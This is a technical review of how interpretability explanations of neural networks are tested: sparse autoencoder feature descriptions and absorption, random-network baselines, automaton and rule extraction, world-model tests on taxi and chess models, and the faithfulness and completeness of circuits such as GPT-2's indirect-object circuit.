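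Some features need both tests because a surface cue could produce either kind of error. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that features which seem to represent reasoning may instead respond to cues that often accompany it. If such a feature tracks a word like "therefore", it will fire on that word in a recipe and fail to fire on reasoning that doesn't use it. They insert cue tokens into text and use a language model to help look for counterexamples.

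### How a feature comes to have exceptions

Feature absorption sometimes causes low sensitivity. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe features that seem to represent a general concept but don't activate on some instances of it, because more specific features activate instead.

The main example is a feature in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. It fires on tokens that start with S and detects them with an F1 of 0.81. But it does not fire on "short", where a different feature that responds to variants of that word fires instead.

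The training objective explains why. An SAE has to reproduce the network's activations while keeping its own features as inactive as possible. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", at right angles and each of length 1. For most words in S, the relevant part of the activation is p, and for "short" it is p + c. The SAE has two ways to reproduce both cases exactly:

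| | Features that fire on "short" | Total activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| One feature for p, one for c | Both, at strength 1 | 2 |
| One feature for p, one for (p + c)/√2 | Only the second, at strength √2 | about 1.41 |

The solution in the second row is cheaper, whether the penalty depends on total activation or on the number of active features. It does require the "starts with S" feature to stay silent on "short". The feature can do this by reading the activation along p − c, because

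p · (p − c) = 1, but (p + c) · (p − c) = 0

Chanin and colleagues saw the same thing in a small experiment with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE learned a version of the more general feature that didn't activate when the specific one was present.

The researchers also showed that Gemma still had the information that its "starts with S" feature had missed. On "short", the specific feature contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general feature normally does. Ablating the specific feature had by far the largest effect on Gemma's ability to name the first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

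The description "words that start with S" would fit every text that activates the general feature. "Short" never appears as an activating token, so nothing in those texts suggests an exception. Even a sensitivity test would probably miss it, since failing to activate on one word among thousands hardly changes the average. The error matters most when someone uses the feature as an alarm. A deception feature could fail to activate on exactly those kinds of deception that have their own features, and its average sensitivity might still look fine.

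Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, which fits the decline in sensitivity with width. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it only includes cases where the general feature doesn't fire at all and one specific feature has a much larger effect than all the others. Making an SAE less sparse doesn't solve the problem. In very sparse SAEs, first-letter features tended to miss words with the right letter, so a description such as "starts with S" is too broad. In less sparse SAEs, they tended to fire on words with the wrong letter, so the same description is too narrow.

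Later work has made the idea more precise. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption as a general feature being inactive on a set of inputs, with probability above zero, that belong to a more specific concept. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, study a related case in which a whole family of concepts, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear, collapses into one shared direction. Suppose k of the specific concepts are present, each differs from the shared direction by an amount α, and every active feature costs λ. Using a feature for each concept costs λk. Using only the shared one costs λ plus an error of α²k, which is less when

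λ > α²k / (k − 1)

The threshold is 2α² with two concepts and approaches α² as the number of concepts grows. Here the general feature survives and the specific ones disappear, the reverse of what happened to "short". Someone who sees mostly apples in the top texts and labels the surviving feature "apple" would describe it too specifically.

Others are trying to build the hierarchy into the SAE. A natural requirement is that a general feature fire whenever one of its specific features does. *Tree SAE* (2026) points out that this is not enough, because a feature that fires very often will meet the requirement for many unrelated features. Similarly, a description can get perfect coverage by predicting that its feature always fires.

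### Random networks and random dictionaries

All these tests check whether a description fits its feature, but even a perfect fit doesn't show that training put the feature in the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then ran a standard pipeline on 100 features from each SAE.

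In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions had similar scores. In the smallest, features from the trained version scored clearly higher. An earlier study of one-layer models had also found a clear difference. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. Scores then dropped to near chance, so the pipeline doesn't give high scores to just any features.

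The descriptions of the random networks' features may well have been correct. Most of those features responded to one token or a few, and a network with random weights still preserves information about which token came in. "Fires on the word 'river'" can therefore be a true description of a feature in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, and found that features became less tied to individual tokens in later layers of trained networks but not of random ones. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference.

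Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which contains the features' directions. One baseline had random directions that never changed, and another had a random encoder. In a third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, training could adjust the directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

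On interpretability, the soft-frozen baseline scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE 0.90. The random encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. These are the average results of three training runs on two other benchmarks, for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Finding a concept with one feature | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.720 |
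| Soft-frozen directions | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs holds for the best baseline on each benchmark, but the best baseline isn't always the same one. Across all their models and designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on finding concepts and 20 of 30 on editing.

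The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction learned during training. Two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95 leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.31 to a learned direction. This change lowered the concept score from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. Those declines are small, so the benchmarks seem to need little learning of directions.

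Korznikov and colleagues argue that the meaning of a single feature matters, even if features work in groups, because researchers label and manipulate features one at a time. The team also tried using five features together to find a concept, and the best baselines were still only 3% to 8% behind the trained SAEs.

Another reply is that the benchmarks are at fault. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of SAEBench's measures, partly with artificial data whose true features were known. Two failed badly, and one of these gave a dictionary made of the true features a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Measures that use a few features to detect a concept did better and generally rose as SAEs recovered more of the true features. Chanin couldn't check the interpretability score this way, because artificial features have no meaning to describe. On repeated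 runs with one real SAE, that score was quite stable, and a difference of 0.016 was enough to be reliable. By that standard, the trained SAE's lead of 0.02 over the soft-frozen baseline may be real, but it is tiny.

This defense is compatible with much of what the critics claim. Korznikov and colleagues say that their results are "not a verdict against SAEs", and Heap and colleagues don't deny that SAEs find learned features in trained networks. The baselines show that a high interpretability score isn't enough to conclude that an SAE has found the features a network learned. The baselines may also understate the difference between trained and random SAEs, because Korznikov and colleagues used random inactive texts in their interpretability test. If trained features have sharper boundaries, a test with near misses would be more likely to show it.

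## Testing extracted rules and automata

An extracted automaton accepts or rejects any string without human judgment, so testers can generate both kinds of string equally easily and check whether the network classifies them the same way. With a verbal description such as "plural nouns", someone has to judge whether a text fits, and two judges may disagree.

### Extracting an automaton by querying the network

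Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from recurrent networks using L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an unknown set of strings from a teacher that answers two types of query. In a membership query, the learner names a string and the teacher answers whether it belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

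Suppose the network accepts strings of balanced parentheses, and the current automaton accepts them only up to a nesting depth of two. Then the counterexample "((()))" shows that the automaton is over-specific. If the automaton instead accepted every string that ends in a closing parenthesis, "))" would show that it is over-general. Either way, L* adds at least one state, so some strings that led to the same state now lead to different ones. Because L* learns from both kinds of mistake, the limit that Gold proved for learners that see only positive examples does not apply to it.

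A tester can answer a membership query by running the string through the trained network. Equivalence queries are harder because nobody can run every string. Weiss and colleagues therefore built a second, rougher automaton by dividing the network's activation space into regions and treating each region as a state. They searched for strings that the two automata classified differently and ran those strings through the network. If the L* automaton was wrong, the string was a counterexample, and if the rougher automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions and searched again.

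Every counterexample from this method is a real error, but the search can stop too early, because the two automata may agree with each other while both differ from the network. In 36 of 54 runs on small random languages, the method recovered exactly the language the network was trained on. In one run, it settled on a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

Another network had learned to recognize simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search still found seven counterexamples, each within ten seconds. The automaton's answers follow from the network's, since the two disagree on every counterexample:

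| String | Automaton at that point | Network | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| @@y.net | accepts | rejects | reject |
| 25.net | rejects | accepts | reject |
| 5x.nem | rejects | accepts | reject |
| 0ch.nom | accepts | rejects | reject |
| 9s.not | accepts | rejects | reject |
| 2hs.net | rejects | accepts | reject |
| @cp.net | accepts | rejects | reject |

Four of these strings showed that the automaton was too broad, and three showed that it was too narrow. Those three also refute the claim that the network had learned what an email address is, because the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. A version of the method that searched for counterexamples among random strings found none of them in 400 seconds.

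The search was much better at refuting explanations of this network than at finding a good one. After about three minutes, L* produced an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and the extraction then ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned.

### Fidelity on a test set

It takes less work to compare the automaton and the network on a fixed set of strings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, define fidelity as the share of test strings that both classify the same way:

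fidelity = 1 − |B △ P| / |X|

Here X is the test set, and B △ P contains the strings that only the network or only the automaton accepts. Both kinds of error lower the score, so the score is two-sided in principle.

In practice, fidelity depends on which strings are in X. Wang and colleagues point out that fidelity is trivially 1 if the network and the automaton both classify the whole test set correctly. For example, an automaton for correct email addresses would have had perfect fidelity to the email network on the 2,000 test strings, although it wrongly predicts that the network rejects "25.net".

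Fidelity is also a form of accuracy, so it can hide errors on rare cases. One of the languages in the study consists of strings that contain only 1s. Of the 1,024 strings of ten binary digits, one belongs to it. An automaton that rejects everything would therefore agree with a perfect network on 99.9% of these strings, but its coverage would be zero. When Weiss and colleagues tried an older extraction method on the email network, it did return an automaton that rejected every string.

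To make the comparison less trivial, Wang and colleagues flipped the labels of four training strings before training the networks. Most of the extracted automata still had a fidelity of at least 0.89. But for one network that classified 99% of strings correctly, fidelity was only 0.40.

They also searched near strings that a network already classified correctly. They took 200-digit strings, changed one digit at a time, and looked for versions that still belonged to the language but that the network rejected. One simple network had classified every short string in its test set correctly, but on long strings in the language it withstood the search only 4% of the time.

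### Rules with exceptions

Friedman and colleagues got their rules from the weights of GPT-2 small. They trained an SAE on the output of each attention head and used two scores to examine how features in the head's input affect each feature in its output. The attention score measures how strongly a token with one input feature attends to an earlier token with another. The value score measures how much the earlier token then raises or lowers the output feature.

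When both scores are positive, the result is a skip-gram rule. For example, the rule "If ... then" predicts that the output feature fires on "then" if "If" came earlier. When the attention score is high but the value score is negative, the result is an absence rule, such as "Montreal" suppressing "English".

One output feature follows the skip-gram rule "://" ... "com" and fires at the end of web addresses such as "http://video.cnbc.com". It does not fire at the end of "http://twitter.com". The scores show why:

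| Earlier token | Attention score from "com" | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| twitter | 0.097 | −0.007 |

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so any attention that "twitter" receives is taken away from "://". "Twitter" barely lowers the feature directly and suppresses it mostly by diverting this attention.

In a counting rule, the outcome depends on how often a token appears, or on whether promoting tokens outnumber suppressing ones. For example, one feature in the first layer fires more strongly when "games" appears several times. Friedman and colleagues found only a few such rules, and their yes-or-no scoring could not measure how well a rule predicts how strongly a feature activates.

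Absence rules are more common. To find them, the researchers took each feature's strongest skip-gram and looked for another input feature that attracts more attention and has a negative value score. They report such a rule for "over a fourth" of first-layer features in one place and "over a third" in another, and for a majority of features across all layers. These figures count exceptions that the weights make possible, which may rarely matter on real text. Between 5% and 25% of texts that matched a skip-gram also contained its suppressing feature, and activations on those texts were lower on average.

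The researchers also tested the exceptions directly. They took texts that matched a skip-gram in the first layer and prepended the suppressing word one to four times. The average activation fell further with each copy. This is a good exclusion test because every altered text still fits the skip-gram rule, which predicts that the feature will fire.

The main evaluation was much less demanding. For each feature, it used the texts with the highest activations as positive cases and an equal number of random texts on which the feature was inactive as negative cases, with about 50 of each in the final score. On this test, roughly 100 skip-gram rules per feature were enough to describe most features well. But a random inactive text will hardly ever contain "://", "twitter" and "com" in the right order, so the web address rule would score about the same with or without its exception. Friedman and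 colleagues acknowledge that their design favors recall over precision.

Average precision can also mislead because a set of rules that predicts nothing gets a precision of 1. If the rules for half the features never fired on the test texts and the rules for the other half had a precision of 0.8, the average would be 0.9. Short rule lists are most likely to benefit, since they match the fewest texts. Reporting how many features got no positive predictions and averaging precision over the rest would be more informative.

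### Rules that are supposed to guarantee a prediction

The web address rule fails because it lacks a condition. Some explanations are meant to list every condition that matters for a particular prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, call such a rule an anchor. If its conditions hold, the model's prediction should stay the same whatever the other features are. For a model that predicts income, one anchor was that if a person has at most a high school education, the model predicts "$50,000 or less".

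To check an anchor, the method generates other inputs z that satisfy the rule and compares the model's predictions f(z) with its prediction f(x) for the original input:

precision = P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies the rule )

The anchors method looks for the shortest rule with an estimated precision of at least 95%. The search therefore includes the exclusion test, which uses only inputs that fit the rule. The method has no coverage test, because an anchor isn't meant to explain every input with the same prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues report "coverage", but they mean the share of inputs to which a rule applies.

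The 95% holds only for the distribution the inputs come from. One anchor for a model that answers questions about images was the rule that if a question about a certain picture contains "What", the model answers "banana". The test questions came from a crude language model and included "What is the man made of?" The anchor shows that the model's answer barely depends on the question, but the 95% might not hold for questions people would ask.

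For some models, a tester can replace sampling with an exact search. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, did this for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. They translated each model into a logical formula and used a solver to look for an input that met the rule's conditions but got a different prediction. If the solver proves there is no such input, the rule holds for every possible input.

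They illustrate this with a tiny model that sorts animals into seven classes. Each class has one tree that checks one feature, and the class with the highest score wins:

| Class | Feature its tree checks | Score for a pit viper | Score for a toad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | feathers | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | six legs | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | fins | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
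| Invertebrate | backbone | −0.0550 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | milk | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | venomous | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

For the pit viper, the anchor method produced the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, therefore reptile". The toad satisfies all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian because it has no tail. The rule leaves out the tail and includes hair and teeth, which the model never uses.

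To repair a rule, Ignatiev and colleagues start from the full description of the animal and delete one condition at a time, as long as the solver confirms that the remaining conditions still guarantee the prediction. They try the conditions outside the original rule first, to keep more of that rule. For the pit viper, this leaves "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail". Under these conditions, the reptile score is at least −0.0445 and the other six scores are at most −0.0537, so the model always predicts a reptile, even if the animal isn't venomous.

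The researchers then checked anchors for every distinct case in five standard datasets. They call a rule "optimistic" if it has a counterexample, which makes it over-general, and "pessimistic" if it holds but has conditions it doesn't need, which makes it over-specific:

| Dataset | Over-general | Over-specific | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Lending | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
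| Recidivism | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Compas (reoffending) | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| German (credit) | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

These figures are less damaging to anchors than they sound. A rule counts as over-general if a single possible input breaks it, and the solver may combine features that never occur together in a real person. An anchor is only supposed to preserve the prediction on about 95% of sampled inputs, and nearly all of these rules could have met that standard. The search does refute the reading suggested by the title *Nothing Else Matters*, that features outside the rule cannot change the prediction.

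The stronger guarantee makes the rules longer. In the German credit data, anchors averaged 2.2 conditions, and the repaired or refined rules averaged 9.0. The check took less than 1.4 seconds per rule on average, but these models had only 50 trees per class, each at most three levels deep, and a comparable proof for a transformer is much harder.

### Valid next steps and the state behind them

Researchers sometimes already have an automaton and want to know whether a network has learned it. For example, a street map is an automaton in which each state pairs a taxi's current intersection with its destination. If a network has learned the map, it should treat all the routes the map allows, and only those, as possible.

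The usual test is a coverage test, which checks whether the network's most likely next step is one the map allows. It is very easy to pass. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions.

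Their alternative uses a result from automata theory, the Myhill-Nerode theorem. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations, so testers can check whether a model merges histories that should be equivalent and separates those that should not:

- In the compression test, they take two routes to the same intersection with the same destination. They sample 30 continuations that the model considers possible after the first route, and check whether it also considers them possible after the second. One failure is enough for the pair to score zero.
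- In the distinction test, they take routes to two different states. Recall is the share of the continuations that are legal from only one of the states that the model also allows from only that state. Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct.

A continuation counts as possible if the model gives each step a probability above 1%. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on routes through Manhattan that were the shortest paths, shortest paths with simulated traffic, or random walks:

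| Training routes | Legal next step | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| With traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models look perfect on the usual test. The random-walk model also separates different states almost perfectly, but it fails the compression test half the time. It scores 100% on compression when continuations are one step long, so the failures appear only with longer continuations.

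A compression failure can involve either an exclusion failure or a coverage failure, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Both routes lead to the same state, so the continuation is legal after both or after neither, but the model accepts it after only one. If the continuation is legal, the model was wrong to reject it after the other route, which is an exclusion failure. If it is illegal, the model was wrong to accept it, which is a coverage failure.

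The low scores corresponded to fragile behavior. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 75% of the turns for the random-walk model, 74% of its routes were still valid. For the board game Othello, a model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98.

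### Searching for an illegal move

The 1% threshold is a weakness of these tests. A model trained only on shortest paths can reasonably give a detour a probability below 1%, and the test then counts the detour as impossible under the model. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) avoids the threshold by testing only whether a model is sound, meaning that its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence.

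They trained 24 chess models and tested them against an adversary that always makes legal moves. On each turn, the adversary picks the move after which the model assigns the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the models was sound, although those trained on the largest datasets had produced legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on their test games. Against one model trained on ten million random games, the adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games. An opponent that moved at random did so in 67%. The detour method of Vafa and colleagues, which picks the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, did so in 52%. A model that withstands the detour method may therefore still fail against a stronger adversary.

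The most robust models had learned from 16 million human games. When play began from openings in their training data, the adversary beat one of them about 39% of the time. When play began after 60 random legal moves, the adversary beat it 86% of the time. The model's apparent soundness seems to have come partly from staying in familiar positions.

A model is sound if every move it allows is legal, so a model that allowed only one legal reply to each position and ruled out the others would still be sound. Balogh and Jelasity accept this because, by Gold's theorem, no learner can be sure of recovering the complete set of legal sequences from examples.

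### A correct map and wrong turns

None of these behavioral tests shows why a model fails. It may have learned the wrong automaton, or it may have learned the right one and lost track of the current state. Some researchers have instead looked for the automaton's states inside the network. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025), transformers learned to predict symbols from three automata. On two of them, the transformers were always right, and the automaton's states were linearly separable in the activations. On the third, accuracy reached only 98.3%, and the states were not fully separable.

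*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the compression and distinction tests to neurons. Prompts that lead to the same state should activate mostly the same neurons, and prompts that lead to different states should activate different ones. A transformer that wrote out its intermediate steps did well, and the paper concludes that it had recovered the automaton. But a model can continue two prompts differently even when they activate mostly the same neurons, so the neuron tests are weaker evidence about behavior than the original tests.

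A probe could read the position of the pieces from the activations of Balogh and Jelasity's chess models, but the models often did not use what the probe read. In one experiment, the adversary tried to make the probe's reading as wrong as possible. When this led one of the models trained on human games to make an illegal move, about 81% of the time the move was also illegal on the board the probe read.

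In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined the taxi model that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random walks, and reached a different conclusion about its map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy. They also tested whether the model uses this information, by editing its activations to change the taxi's represented position to another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that was correct from the new position. It chose that turn in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections, and never without the edit.

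They then examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations after both routes indicated the same, correct intersection. The model had merged the two routes correctly and made its error later, on the continuation. When the researchers moved the destination farther away without changing the initial routes, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167.

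They propose that the model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions. On long, unusual rides, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for another can exceed it. If so, strengthening the correct signal should help, and it did. The compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691, and the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The gain in compression score closes only about a third of the gap to a perfect score, so either the correction was incomplete or the model has other problems too.

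Vafa and colleagues were right that the model doesn't reliably follow the map of Manhattan. They also inferred that its internal map was incoherent, but a plausible alternative was that the model had a good map and sometimes tracked its position incorrectly. Both explanations predict failures on the compression test, so distinguishing them required an intervention on the activations.

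## Testing a circuit

To test a circuit, researchers run it alone, with everything outside it ablated, and compare its output with the full model's.

The most studied example is a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave the model unfinished sentences. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. They measured the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the subject. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them.

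The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the "name mover" heads attend less to "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it. The circuit also includes heads that lower the score of the correct name, and backup name movers, which take over when the regular ones are ablated.

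The claim covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the model's other main components, its MLP layers, intact in all their experiments. Ablating every MLP layer except the first made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads do not perform the whole computation.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the same average for the circuit when everything outside it is ablated. Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with its average output over sentences that contain three unrelated names. They judged the circuit by three criteria.

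A circuit is faithful if this gap is small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The IOI circuit's faithfulness score was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference. Faithfulness tests behavior, because it compares only outputs.

A circuit is complete if it still matches the model after the same components are removed from both:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C

Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C1 and C2, either of which is enough to produce the answer. C1 alone is perfectly faithful. But if the tester removes C1 from both the circuit and the model, the circuit is empty and the model still answers correctly through C2. The completeness test therefore checks the circuit's components, and it can also rule out the rival explanation that a second circuit does the same work. This kind of redundancy occurs in GPT-2, where ablating all the name movers at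 once lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

A circuit is minimal if every component v matters in at least some situation:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large for some subset K of C that does not contain v

This also tests components, but for unnecessary ones inside the circuit instead of missing ones outside it. The subset K allows for backups. If the proposed circuit is C1 and C2 together, removing one component of C1 changes nothing until C2 is removed. Lan and colleagues give a simpler condition, that removing any single component must make the match worse, which would wrongly reject this circuit.

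Completeness is much harder to establish than minimality. Showing that a component matters takes only one suitable K, but completeness must hold for every subset, and 26 heads have about 67 million. The IOI circuit looked complete when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for bad subsets by adding one component at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Every component passed the minimality test, but the threshold was only 1% of the logit difference.

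They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so someone choosing by faithfulness alone would have picked it. But removing random subsets or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

None of the three criteria tests what the heads compute. For example, the heads that detect the repeated name could pass on either the name itself or its position. Wang and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by replacing the heads' activations with activations from other sentences. Activations that indicated a different position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as disrupting the S-inhibition heads did. Activations from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The position explanation correctly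 predicted which replacement would have a large effect and which would not. Causal scrubbing applies similar replacements to a whole proposed algorithm.

Their test of the name movers was less strict. They calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The test compared the name movers with other heads but didn't try words other than names, so it doesn't show whether the name movers would also copy "Paris".

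### Right answers that the model does not give

Faithfulness as defined above compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the test set has two prompts with these logit differences:

| | Model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The faithfulness gap is zero, but the circuit doesn't match the model on the second prompt. The model ranks the subject above the indirect object, while the circuit gives the correct name, so the circuit describes the task better than it describes the model. If the behavior to be explained is "names the indirect object", the circuit's coverage is 1 but its exclusion is only 0.5.

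Taking the difference on each prompt before averaging would reveal the problem, since the average absolute difference is 3. The test set also needs prompts on which the model makes mistakes. The model rarely makes mistakes on the original sentences if the only possible answers are the two names, so a circuit that always chose the right name would have an exclusion of 0.993 on those sentences.

Because the circuit works by detecting repeated names, Wang and colleagues expected the model to make more mistakes when both names are repeated. One example adds a sentence about Mary having a good day between the trip to the store and John's gift of a bottle of milk. The model preferred the subject (John, in this example) in 23.4% of such passages, but in only 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned the subject instead. This was a risky prediction in Popper's sense, although they acknowledge that someone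 could have found such examples without the circuit.

These passages would make good near misses for the circuit itself. A circuit that always named the indirect object would have an exclusion of only about 0.77 on them. Wang and colleagues left the circuit's behavior on these passages for future work. They noted that the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which their analysis does not cover.

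Ordinary sentences may provide enough errors if the scoring is stricter. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small answered 79.7% of IOI prompts correctly. This figure is probably lower because of the scoring, since a model that prefers "the" to either name can still rank the names correctly.

### Looking at the worst prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compared the circuit and the model prompt by prompt. They ablated each connection outside the circuit by replacing its signal with the one from another prompt, here called the donor. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of next-word probabilities:

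KL(M, C) = Σ p_M(t) · ln(p_M(t) / p_C(t))

The sum runs over every possible next token t and is zero if the probabilities are identical. They paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 donors for each of three published circuits and examined the pairs with the highest divergence.

The docstring circuit is part of a small four-layer model that completes documentation for Python functions. In one of the worst cases, the function had the parameters "node", "user", "current", "text", "port" and "item", and the documentation had already covered "current" and "text". The model correctly continued with "port", but the circuit's top answer was "file", which was not in the prompt and came from the donor. The same donor was used in seven of the ten worst cases. Components outside the circuit must therefore be able to influence which parameter comes next.

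The IOI circuit also gave answers that the model did not. For the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them".

One could object that these donors were unfair. Earlier tests of the IOI circuit used donors with the same place and object as the prompt, whereas uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any combination. They reply that the proposed mechanism doesn't depend on the place or object, so changing them should be harmless. They also repeated the test with matched donors:

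| Circuit | Mean KL, any donor | Maximum | Mean KL, matched donor | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Matching the donors greatly reduced the average divergence, so much of the original divergence came from the mismatch. But the worst cases were still bad. After "Jacob gave a necklace to", the model predicted "Stephen", while the IOI circuit confidently repeated "Jacob". The docstring circuit mostly repeated parameters that were already in the prompt. Only the greater-than circuit, which completes phrases such as "lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, held up well. Its top answers in the ten worst cases were all permissible.

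The worst IOI cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that romantic objects activate components outside the circuit. The data included only eight objects, so this hypothesis should be tested on new objects.

Their search took the worst cases from a large sample and did not modify prompts to make them worse. Such a sample can bound a percentile but not the maximum. With 1,049 independent pairs, there is a 95% probability that the value 99.5% of the way up the sorted list is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Bounding the maximum requires a proof that covers every input, as in work on verified circuits.

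KL divergence in its usual direction also penalizes a circuit mainly for neglecting the model's answers, and much less for adding answers the model practically never gives. Suppose the model gives "Mary" and "the" a probability of almost 50% each and "Paris" one in a million, while the circuit gives them 45%, 45% and 10%. The divergence is only about 0.11. Swapping the model and the circuit in the formula raises it to about 1.06, so it helps to report both directions.

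### Tests against chance

A faithfulness gap of 13% means little without a standard of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the requirements for a circuit into statistical tests, each with a null hypothesis that the data can reject. They used a significance level of 5% in all of them. Three tests describe an ideal circuit:

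| Test | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of prompts |
| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full model's |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection from the circuit has a larger effect than at least 90% of removals of irrelevant connections |

The minimality test finds irrelevant connections by adding random paths to the circuit and removing one of the new connections. A circuit passes a test if the null hypothesis is not rejected, and for minimality this must hold for every connection tested.

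Two synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into their models by hand, passed all three tests. A circuit for completing repeated text passed independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed none. Researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and 50% of the greater-than circuit's without much loss of faithfulness.

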